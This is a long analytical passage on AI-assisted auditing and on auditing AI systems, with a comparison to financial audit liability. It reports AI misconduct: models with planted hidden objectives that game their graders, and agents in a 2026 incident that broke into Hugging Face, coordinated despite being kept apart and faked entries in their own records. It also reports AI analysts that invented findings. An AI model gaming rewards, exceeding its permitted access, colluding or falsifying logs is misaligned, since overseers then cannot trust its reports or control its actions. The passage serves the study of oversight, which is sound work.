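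The most practical objection concerns smaller firms. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, points out that they don't have the teams of technology and methodology specialists that the guidance assumes, and rely heavily on outside suppliers. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Britse toezichthouder* (2026) reports that observers already see a growing gap between large and small firms' ability to develop AI. If an expert needs 20 minutes to mark each test contract, 299 tests take about 100 hours. A Big Four firm can spread those hours over thousands of audits, but a firm with 30 audit clients would spend more than three hours per client certifying one tool for one use, and would have to repeat the work after a major update. Small firms could share the work of testing a common product, as long as each also tried it on a sample of its own clients' documents.

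## Does co-auditing work when the thing audited is an AI system?

AI can help outsiders find more faults in an AI system and get through more records than people could ever read. There is much less evidence that people then check the AI's findings well. When an audit firm tests its own tool for reading contracts, someone can open the contract to see whether the tool was right. An outsider examining an AI system often has no such document to check against, depends on the developer for access, and may need the developer's own model to do the audit.

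### Criteria and access

An auditor of a shopping chatbot has no equivalent of a financial auditor's reporting rules and materiality threshold. If the chatbot recommends a £900 laptop to a customer with £800 to spend, one auditor may record a failure and another may consider it ordinary salesmanship.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* reviews 58 works on audits that go beyond an AI model to the system around it. Nearly two-thirds propose a new way of auditing instead of applying an existing one, and the proposals take more than 28 forms, from scorecards to simulations. In aerospace, by contrast, independent auditors follow a certification standard and test the assembled system for faults that arise only when its parts work together. The review cites a finding that over 57% of the measures used to assess responsible AI target the model, and only 3% target the full system. A model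 that works well on its own can still fail in use, for example if a shop's software feeds it last month's prices.

UK company law gives a financial auditor the right to see the company's books and demand explanations from its staff. An AI auditor normally sees only what the developer agrees to show. An experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025 suggests how much access can matter. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the software that graded its answers, even when this made the answers worse. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. Four teams are too few to measure the effect of access, but the result gives auditors good reason to ask for more than the ability to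 exchange messages with a model.

### A trial with 71 student auditors

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, a September 2026 study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, eBay and elsewhere, tested co-auditing on a shopping chatbot. The researchers split the work into six activities and gave AI one of three roles in each. In automated work, AI does the task without a person reviewing each output. In augmented work, AI proposes something and a person decides. Only people do reserved work.

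| Activity | Role of AI | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Augmented | AI suggests test messages; the auditor sends, edits or ignores them |
| Inspect | Reserved | The auditor reads the chatbot's replies and decides whether to continue |
| Reflect | Augmented | AI flags possible failures; the auditor confirms or dismisses them |
| Report | Augmented | AI drafts a report; the auditor edits and submits it |
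| Synthesise | Automated | AI groups the findings from many audits |
| Review | Reserved | Specialists decide which findings matter |

An auditor might ask the chatbot which supplements someone could take in place of a medicine they can't afford. If the chatbot replies that a herbal product controls blood sugar, the auditing AI flags an unproven medical claim, and the auditor decides whether the reply is a failure. The researchers settled on this division of work after 15 sessions with three industry practitioners, and they accept that other divisions are possible.

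The 71 auditors were students on one course at a US university, and most had never tried to make an AI system fail. Each spent 12 minutes looking for failures with AI help and 12 minutes without it. About half started with the AI, so that practice would not favour either condition. The main measure was the share of test messages that the student judged to have made the chatbot fail.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
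|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful messages, all students | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Different approaches per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Messages rated high or critical in severity | 35 of 248 | 133 of 310 |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The rise in the success rate is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was uneven. Thirty students did better with AI, six did worse, and 35 recorded no success either way. AI also led individual students to try more approaches and products. The number of types of failure rose slightly too, but that could be due to chance. As a group, the students had already tried every approach without AI, so the tool spread known approaches to more people rather than leading the group to new ones.

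The suggestions also affected what students wrote themselves. When students had AI suggestions, 12.9% of their own messages succeeded, compared with 4.4% when they had no AI. They may have learned from the suggestions, but six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, and one began to write in the same style. If every auditor of a chatbot learns from the same tool, they may all overlook the same failures.

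Students seldom changed what the AI had written. The AI flagged a possible failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges. Students recorded the same type of failure as the AI in 264 of those, and the same severity in 222. They submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unedited. One student said that with AI "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

This looks like automation bias, but many of the matches may mean only that the student left a field alone. The students counted only 51 messages as successes, so in at least 213 exchanges they kept the AI's type of failure in the record without counting the message as a success. The flags are also hard to interpret, because at least 224 of the 275 concerned messages that the students did not count as successes. More than four in five flags were false alarms if the students were right, but if the AI was right, the students missed most of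 the chatbot's failures.

No independent expert judged the conversations, so nobody knows which it was. For the same reason, the higher success rate may partly reflect students whom the AI had persuaded to see failures. Students had either all three tools or none, so the experiment can't separate the tools' effects. The participants were also students in a short classroom exercise, with no opinion to sign or reputation to lose. Professional auditors might check more carefully, or they might check less carefully if they had hundreds of reports to finish.

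The researchers then showed the results to four practitioners who evaluate AI for online retail. One looked first at the most severe failures and another at the most common kind. A third would escalate any failure that involved privacy or fairness, however rare. Financial auditors also disagree about materiality, but they start from a shared definition.

The practitioners also wanted to know what the students had tested, and whether they could repeat a successful test after someone had fixed the chatbot. They had doubts about the auditing tools too, including whether the suggested tests were up to date. "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents," one said, meaning the agents that attack a system to find its weaknesses. If a repeated audit finds that the chatbot fails less often in March than in January, the chatbot may have improved, or someone may have changed the tool that detects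 failures. An auditor can tell which happened only by recording the versions of both the chatbot and the tool.

### Agents that audit models

Anthropic has gone further and let AI agents run the investigation themselves. In July 2025 it published results for three kinds of auditing agent, which its researchers tested on models with faults they had planted. The first kind investigated the model with the hidden objective. A single agent identified the objective in 13% of attempts, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. The second kind wrote tests for a suspected behaviour, which distinguished a model with the behaviour from a normal one 88% of the time. The third held large numbers of short conversations with a model and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

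These headline figures measure how many planted faults the agents found, but not how often an agent would report a fault in a sound model. An auditor needs both. Suppose an auditor examines 100 models, five of which have a hidden objective. The agent finds the objective in 42% of those five and wrongly reports one in 5% of the other 95. The auditor then gets about two true findings and five false ones, and somebody has to work out which are true.

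*AuditBench*, published in early 2026 by researchers including some at Anthropic, tested an auditing agent on 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Some tools that revealed a behaviour well when tested alone did not help the agent find it. A firm that certifies tools separately could therefore overestimate how well an agent will use them. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, which nobody has labelled in advance.

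### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also let outsiders investigate, and both sides published their reports on the same day in August.

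The outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

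The main evidence was a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read a transcript of 2 million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 130,000 hours, or more than 75 years of full-time work.

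The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators read a small number of excerpts the agents had picked out, and checked other work where they could. METR admits that they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent". Its report describes some events based on AI summaries that nobody had checked closely against the transcript.

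The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent had acted deceptively. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors. It also says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI, so the realistic alternative was a much smaller one.

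In one check, the investigators tested whether they had the right transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that had produced each one. Financial auditors test for missing sales in the same way when they trace delivery notes to the sales ledger. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because of gaps, the transcripts included only a little over 90% of that activity. This method can't find messages that agents sent elsewhere. METR knew that there were some, but judged from the transcripts that they were a small minority.

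The investigation had other limits. The investigators couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack, and they couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI told them the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction. Some agents had also tampered with their own records. METR found faked entries in about 7% of transcripts, all small and obvious, but could not rule out subtler ones. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies.

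A financial auditor with these doubts about a client's records would have to consider qualifying the opinion. METR answered seven questions it had agreed on with OpenAI and said where it was unsure, but it gave no overall opinion. This approach suits a first investigation of a new kind of event, but readers can't treat the result as reasonable assurance that nothing important is missing.

### Can the auditor use the developer's model?

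GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the attack. METR estimates that about 5% of the agents ran on it, and nearly all the rest on the internal research model. When Sol analysed the transcripts, it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' conduct look better than it was. The investigators did not notice Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught it if it had. An accountant asked to investigate colleagues for a fraud he or she had joined would have to decline.

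The student study had a milder version of the problem. Its auditing tools and its chatbot all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, so the tools may have been least likely to detect the mistakes they would have made. Neither project repeated its analysis with an unrelated model, so the size of the effect is unknown. Buying the tool from another company would not remove the effect, because models from different companies share many errors.

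An unrelated tool would at least reduce the auditor's dependence on the developer. METR accepted free use of Sol worth about $400,000. Sol's cybersecurity filters at first interfered with the analysis, and the investigators needed OpenAI to switch them off and to raise the limit on how much text they could process. OpenAI cooperated, but a less willing developer could slow an audit by delaying such changes, even if it provided every document the auditor requested.

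Developers are unlikely to let auditors send confidential transcripts to a competitor's model. An auditor could instead run an openly available model on computers at the developer's office, if such a model is good enough. People could then read the transcripts on which the two tools disagree, and some that neither flagged. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 5%, auditors would need 59 tests without a failure. At 100 hours per test, that would take 5,900 hours, so they would probably have to sample passages instead of whole transcripts.

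The terms of access also affect independence. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, apart from cuts described in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also discloses that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of its decisions about drafting and cuts, whereas few financial auditors are as open about the pressure to keep a client.

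A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, with laws to compel it after serious incidents. METR has also asked for more access. It says investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the investigators had most of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but they could not run the main model, and how its behaviour arose in training was out of scope.

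### Who may audit, and who signs?

Illinois is the first US state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models must hire an outside auditor every year.

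The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, which centre on a safety framework that the developer writes, publishes and must follow. The developer sets the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, so an auditor could correctly report that a developer complied with a weak framework. The Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but in US accounting that phrase refers to standards for auditing financial statements, which contain no test of whether a model is safe.

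| | UK audit of accounts | Illinois audit of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Accounting rules and company law | The Act, including the developer's own framework |
| Who may audit | A registered firm | A third party with "demonstrated competence"; the Act requires no licence |
| Access | A legal right to books and explanations | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
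| Who signs | The engagement partner, for the firm | The lead auditor |
| Who can face a penalty for a poor audit | The firm and the partner | Nobody under the Act, though other law still applies |

Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether free use of the developer's model would count. It also doesn't restrict which AI tools the auditor may use. The audit report must describe the methodology, which should reveal any use of the developer's own model.

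A developer's security rules could determine which tool auditors use. The developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may limit note-taking and copying. An auditor who can't copy the transcripts can't load them into an outside tool, and may have to use whatever the developer provides.

The lead auditor's signature certifies the results, much as an engagement partner's does, but the lead auditor faces weaker consequences if the certification is wrong. The FRC can fine an engagement partner personally, as it did after Carillion's collapse. The Illinois penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to developers. Only the state's Attorney General can seek them, and the Act gives members of the public no right to sue. A developer could still sue a careless auditor for breach of contract, but would have little reason to if it had received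 an undeserved clean report.

California has started by regulating the auditors instead. In September 2026 its governor signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary and says the organizations must be independent of those they assess. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The Illinois Act has no such register from which the state could remove a bad auditor.

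According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft of the bill would have helped developers defend themselves against injury lawsuits. If an approved body had certified the model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. An injured person could then have lost their case because of a careless certificate. The summary of the final law contains no such presumption. It describes a duty for the designated organisations to report each year to the agency and the Legislature, but mentions no individual who must sign an assessment.

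President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so an auditor who did poor work under it would be accountable only under its contract with the company and any general law that applies.

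## Should the person who signs carry the whole responsibility?

A UK engagement partner who signs a bad audit report can lose the right to audit. The firm pays any damages, and the developer of a faulty AI tool can often limit its loss to a year's fees. The law therefore doesn't make the partner carry the whole responsibility, but the partner's signature makes it easier for the firm and the developer to avoid blame. The firm can point out that its partner approved the evidence, and the developer can say that an auditor was supposed to check the output.

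Being responsible for an audit can mean having to explain it, deserving blame for it, facing a penalty or paying for the loss. The same person does not have to take on all four, and much of the disagreement about signatures comes from treating the four as one.

### The argument from control

The case against making the signatory solely responsible runs as follows:

1. People deserve blame for a failure only if they had enough control over it and could have known what they needed to know.
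2. A reviewer who approves an AI result that nobody on the team can check may have had neither the control nor the knowledge.
3. Such a reviewer doesn't deserve blame if the result is wrong.
4. A rule that makes the signatory answer for everything blames the reviewer anyway.
5. Under that rule, a signature can settle whom to blame without anyone having overseen the AI.

*The responsibility gap* (2004), by Andreas Matthias, starts from the link between blame and control. People normally hold a machine's operator responsible when the machine works as its manual describes, because the manual lets the operator predict and control it. If the machine departs from the manual, they hold the manufacturer responsible. Matthias argues that a machine that keeps learning fits neither rule. He imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and makes an executive wait on the 34th floor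 for half an hour and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, which Matthias calls a responsibility gap.

Having a person check all of a machine's results could close the gap, but it would remove much of the reason for using the machine. Matthias considers such a check for a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if such experts were available, nobody would need the machine. Audit firms face a milder version of this problem. A person who reads all 3,000 of a manufacturer's sales contracts can answer for their contents, but the firm bought an AI contract reader to avoid that work.

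The argument is weaker for audit tools than for Matthias's elevator, because a firm can keep a tool on one version and measure how often it fails. Matthias doesn't accept statistics as an answer, writing that even if 97% of elevators run close to their best, this is no guarantee against an error. But auditors promise only reasonable assurance, and a partner needs a measured failure rate to decide whether a tool can help provide it. If tests show that a tool misses up to 5% of return rights, the partner can't know which contracts it will misread, but she can know roughly what risk she is taking. A partner who has no control over a particular error may still have had plenty of control over the decision to rely on the tool.

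### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame the nearest human operator for an accident without regard to how much control that person had. This protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot mistakenly raised the nose, which stalled the plane. As the nose rose further, the computer rejected the extreme readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still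 had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and … the final authority as to" the operation of an aircraft, much as auditing standards make the engagement partner responsible for an audit. Elish argues that autopilot certification adds to the problem, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, and only the pilot is left to blame.

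An audit firm could do the same thing by accident. Suppose it certifies a tool that reads contracts, on condition that an auditor reviews the output. If the tool skips a scanned letter, the firm can record a failure of review instead of a fault in the tool, even if no reviewer could reasonably have found the letter.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and investigators blamed the manufacturer's software. Elish notes that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and that the accidents became public after months of inquiry. Audit investigations are slow too. The FRC announced its fines more than five years after Carillion collapsed, and it fined the firm far more than the partner. Elish studied a few accidents and public perceptions of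 them, not legal liability, so her cases show how a moral crumple zone can form but not how often it does.

### Oversight that protects the people in charge

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, found a similar pattern in public policy. He surveyed 41 documents, 23 of them passed or proposed laws, and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them. The policies also do harm by reassuring the public about flawed algorithms and by moving responsibility from the leaders and suppliers who chose a system to the staff who operate it. Green argues that responsibility would shift this way even if human review worked well.

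In one of Green's examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief disciplined a detective and a commanding officer and blamed the arrest on a "horrible investigation". According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had investigated badly, but they hadn't decided that the police should use the system.

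Green wants what he calls institutional oversight. A government agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human review works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

Green's criticism applies only partly to audits. An engagement partner usually has more power than a police detective, and an audit firm has to pay for its negligence whatever its partner did. The criticism is more relevant to the seniors and managers who review AI output without having chosen the tool, and to developers whose contracts tightly cap their liability. Green's demand for evidence would suit audit firms. Before a firm counts human review as a safeguard, it could plant errors to show that reviewers catch them. Public approval of each tool would be less practical, because the tests may involve clients' confidential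 documents.

### Replies in defence of the signature

A partner chooses the job, is well paid for it and can refuse to sign. This is a strong reply to the argument from control, because people can be to blame for a risk they took earlier. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it crashes, but is still to blame for driving while exhausted. Similarly, a partner who relies on an untested tool may be to blame for that choice, even if she could not have spotted the error later.

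The reply holds only to the extent that the partner is free to refuse. Walton College of Business' *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* discusses research on partners who suffer for correct but unwelcome decisions. Stephen Rowe, one of the researchers, says firms should actively protect such partners from the consequences. A partner who rejects the firm's AI tool three weeks before a deadline may need the same protection. Her pay can justify asking her to bear some of the loss, but it doesn't make her guilty of something she couldn't have prevented.

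Another reply is that making one person answerable gives the firm a reason to test its tools. If five people share the responsibility, each may assume that one of the others has looked at the test results. A partner whose career is at risk will ask to see them, and if enough partners refuse to sign without them, the firm will have to produce them. Partners can apply this pressure only if the firm tells them about the tool's limitations. The pressure is a good reason to require at least one named person to answer for the whole audit, but others could also answer for parts of it, such as the person who approved the tool.

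The third reply separates liability from blame. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness, even if it chose and supervised the employee well. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he moves quickly from claiming that nobody deserves blame to claiming that nobody can justly be held liable. A legislature could close the financial part of the responsibility gap he describes by requiring someone to pay for AI errors without blaming them.

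This answers Matthias well, but it is a poor argument for holding the partner liable rather than the firm. The usual reasons for liability without fault are that whoever pays can prevent the harm or spread its cost, and a firm can do both better than a single partner. A ban from auditing, unlike a bill for damages, condemns the person who receives it, so a regulator should have to show that the partner did something wrong before imposing one.

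### Three reviewers

Suppose an AI tool flags a £12 million sale and displays the letter that lets the customer return the goods. The partner has plenty of time but approves the sale without opening the letter. She can't use the argument from control as an excuse, because she had the evidence, skill and authority to act. She deserves the blame and any penalty. The firm should still pay for the loss because she was working for it, but the tool's developer should owe nothing, since the tool gave the right warning.

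An audit partner can review an AI model's estimate carefully and still have no way to tell that it is wrong. Suppose an insurer's managers expect to pay £400 million in claims over the next ten years. The auditor's AI model, which has forecast claims well for five years, estimates £405 million. The partner has an actuary examine the model, checks the claims data and past forecasts, and makes sure the accounts disclose how uncertain the estimate is. The insurer ends up paying £460 million because the kinds of injuries people claimed for were slowly changing, and the change was too small to detect when the partner signed.

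She doesn't deserve blame for the £60 million. She accepted the job of judging whether the estimate was reasonable, and did it properly. She would be at fault if she had thought the evidence too weak and given a clean opinion anyway. If a regulator punished her just because the forecast was wrong, other partners might avoid auditing insurers or add paperwork to their files, and the estimates would be no better.

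A firm makes its AI contract-reading tool compulsory and cuts the budget for reviewing contracts from 100 hours to ten. The partner asks in writing for 20 more hours to read a sample of 59 of the 2,960 contracts that the tool has passed. The head of audit refuses, the partner signs, and it later emerges that the tool did not read scanned attachments. If 60 of the 2,960 contracts had such attachments, her sample would have had about a 70% chance of including at least one of them.

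The partner shares the blame, because auditing standards required her to act if she lacked the resources, and she could have refused to sign. But the head of audit made the decision that removed the check. A rule that blamed only the partner would give the head of audit no reason to decide differently next year. The senior who did what she could in ten hours deserves much less blame than either of them.

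Blaming only the signatory is fair only in the first of these cases. In the second, there may be nobody to blame, and in the third, blaming the signatory alone protects the person who had the most control.

### How jurors assign blame

In experiments with mock jurors, AI sometimes increases the blame auditors receive and sometimes reduces it. Because all the experiments involve jurors, they are most relevant to the US. In England, a judge would normally decide a negligence claim against an auditor without a jury.

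What the technology does seems to matter. Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Sanderson (2021), in *The effects of the internal control opinion and use of audit data analytics*, compared auditors who tested a sample of sales with auditors who used software to test them all. The figures here come from a 2020 working paper with the same title and may differ from the published ones. The researchers recruited 800 people eligible for jury service in the US, who read about a pension fund suing an auditor that had missed a material misstatement of a shipping company's revenue. The researchers varied the testing method and whether the auditor had publicly reported weaknesses in the company's internal controls.

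About 42% of jurors found the auditor negligent when it had used sampling and reported that the controls were sound. When it had reported weak controls, the figure was about 32%, averaged across sampling and full-population testing. The researchers combined each verdict and the juror's confidence in it into a score from 0 to 100. Sampling led to a score 6.3 points higher than full-population testing when the auditor had reported sound controls, but 4.9 points lower when it had reported weak ones.

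The researchers treated the first gap as real (p = 0.030) and the second as no difference (p = 0.069). They used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in one direction. The more usual two-tailed test would roughly double both p-values, and neither gap would be significant at the 5% level. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that testing everything protects an auditor in court. The software in the experiment applied fixed rules, so jurors might react differently to a language model.

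A public warning had a clearer effect. When the auditor had reported weak controls, jurors blamed it less for the loss, by 0.58 points on a ten-point scale, and blamed the investor more, by 0.64 points. They also blamed the company's managers slightly more, though that difference could be due to chance. These jurors divided responsibility according to who had been warned. The experiment didn't test how they would divide it between the partner, the firm and the software's developer.

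In other experiments, jurors judged auditors more harshly when AI was involved. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) tested a case in which analytics software had produced a long list of exceptions. Jurors judged auditors more negligent when AI, rather than members of the audit team, chose which ones to follow up. In *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity on Auditor Liability*, a 2022 conference paper, jurors were more likely to find negligence when AI had performed an audit procedure than when people had. The effect was larger for complex tasks, and jurors' lower trust in the AI approach helped explain it.

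This may partly reflect a general dislike of delegation. In *Does Susceptibility to the Numerosity Heuristic Impact Juror Assessments of Auditors' Liability?*, jurors judged auditors more negligent for relying on the client's own internal auditors when the audit covered several locations, but not when it covered one.

Libby and Witz (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts on audit firm liability?*, ran two experiments that varied whether a person or AI performed the audit procedures and whether the firm had been careful to appear independent of its client. An apparent conflict of interest had less effect on jurors' judgements of liability when AI did the work, because jurors still saw the auditor as objective and trusted the audit more. That trust could be misplaced, because a firm that wants to please its client can choose a lenient tool or raise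 the score at which the tool flags a transaction.

Fear of blame could also make human review worse. Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) gave actual jurors a hypothetical lawsuit involving a decision aid, a tool that recommends what auditors should do. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held auditors who overrode it more responsible for the audit failure than auditors who never used it. Auditors who followed its wrong advice were held less responsible than those who never used it. When the aid had low reliability, using it made almost no difference. If jurors treat AI in the same way, a partner who doubts a well-regarded tool will often be legally safer following its advice. Personal liability would then discourage her from overruling the tool, even though the ability to overrule it is one of the main reasons for having a human reviewer.

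### Who else could carry it?

The alternatives to the signing partner are the firm, the developer, and a division of responsibility according to who controlled the failure.

| Who is responsible | Incentives | Compensation | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing partner | Careful review, but little influence over the tool | Poor; few individuals could pay a large claim | Easy; the name is on the report |
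| Firm | Better testing, training and staffing | Good, up to its capital and insurance | Easy where it was negligent; liability without fault would need a new law |
| Developer | Better design and clearer warnings, but little influence over how auditors use the tool | Good from a large company, poor from a start-up | Hard; contracts cap liability and defects are difficult to prove |
| Whoever controlled the failure | Each party has a reason to fix what it controls | Slow, unless one party pays first | Costly; it depends on good records |

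Partners take notice when they are personally exposed. *The effect of audit opinion signature on a jury's perception of negligence* (2019) reports that when the US regulator proposed a new requirement to identify partners, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC told it that partners were uneasy about litigation. But a frightened partner can't redesign a tool, and she may respond by following its recommendations too closely.

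Making the firm pay puts pressure on the people who chose the tool, decided how to test it and set the hours for review. But too much liability could keep useful tools out of audits. Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko (2022), in *The effects of person-specific, task, and environmental factors on digital transformation and innovation in auditing*, report that firms hesitate to use data analytics widely, partly because they fear greater legal liability. A court could reduce this problem by holding the tool to the standard of a competent auditor. The firm would then have no legal reason to prefer a careless junior to a more accurate tool, or the reverse. The firm still wouldn't have to pay for every misstatement it missed, so the audit wouldn't become a guarantee.

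Developers know things about their tools that auditors don't, and a low cap on liability gives them less reason to act on that knowledge. Suppose a tool's failure to read scanned letters has a 10% chance each year of causing £20 million of losses at its users' clients, an expected loss of £2 million a year. A £500,000 fix would be well worth the money. But if the developer's contracts limit its total liability to £1 million, its own expected loss is only £100,000 a year, and it may leave the problem alone unless it fears losing customers.

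Making developers pay for every error would go too far, because they can't stop a firm from using a contract reader on documents it wasn't designed for. Matthias suggests that a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers about the dangers of a learning machine, which is a narrower basis for liability. On that basis, a developer that knew its tool skipped scans would have to pay its share of the damages unless it had clearly warned the firm.

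Dividing responsibility by control gives the fairest results in the three cases, but it could leave an injured company suing several parties that all blame each other. The firm and the developer would also hold most of the records needed to decide who was right. It would be better for the firm to compensate the company in full and then recover a share from the developer. If the damages were £3 million and a court found the developer 40% responsible, the firm would pay the full amount and recover £1.2 million. But if their contract capped the developer's liability at £200,000, the firm would have to bear the other £1 million itself. The arrangement would therefore require a change in the law or much tougher negotiation by audit firms. It would also be too expensive for small losses, where arguing over the shares could cost more than the claim.

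Penalties for individuals should be set separately, according to each person's fault. After the third case, a regulator could fine the head of audit for refusing the hours and give the partner a smaller penalty for signing without them. It could do this only if its powers covered managers who don't sign audits and somebody had kept the partner's written request for the hours.

### Insurance and liability caps

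Insurance and caps change how much a responsible party pays, so they can accompany any of these arrangements. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways for society to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Insurance suits the second case well, where a careful auditor and a tested model still got the estimate wrong. However, it pays only if the policy covers losses that involve no negligence or the law makes someone liable for them.

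In the third case, insurance could protect the firm from the consequences of cutting the hours. An insurer can counter this by making the firm pay the first part of each claim and charging more if the firm can't show how often its tools and reviewers fail. Insurers will need several years of claims before they can price this risk accurately. One fault in a widely used tool could also produce claims from many audits at once.

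Liability caps protect audit firms from a claim large enough to destroy them. German law, for example, limits an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence in the audit of a listed company to €16 million. Four firms audit most large listed companies, so the loss of one would leave companies with very little choice. But any loss above a cap falls on the company and its shareholders, who had the least control over the AI. A legislature could give them something in return by offering the cap only to firms and developers that disclose their tools' known limits and error rates before anything goes wrong.
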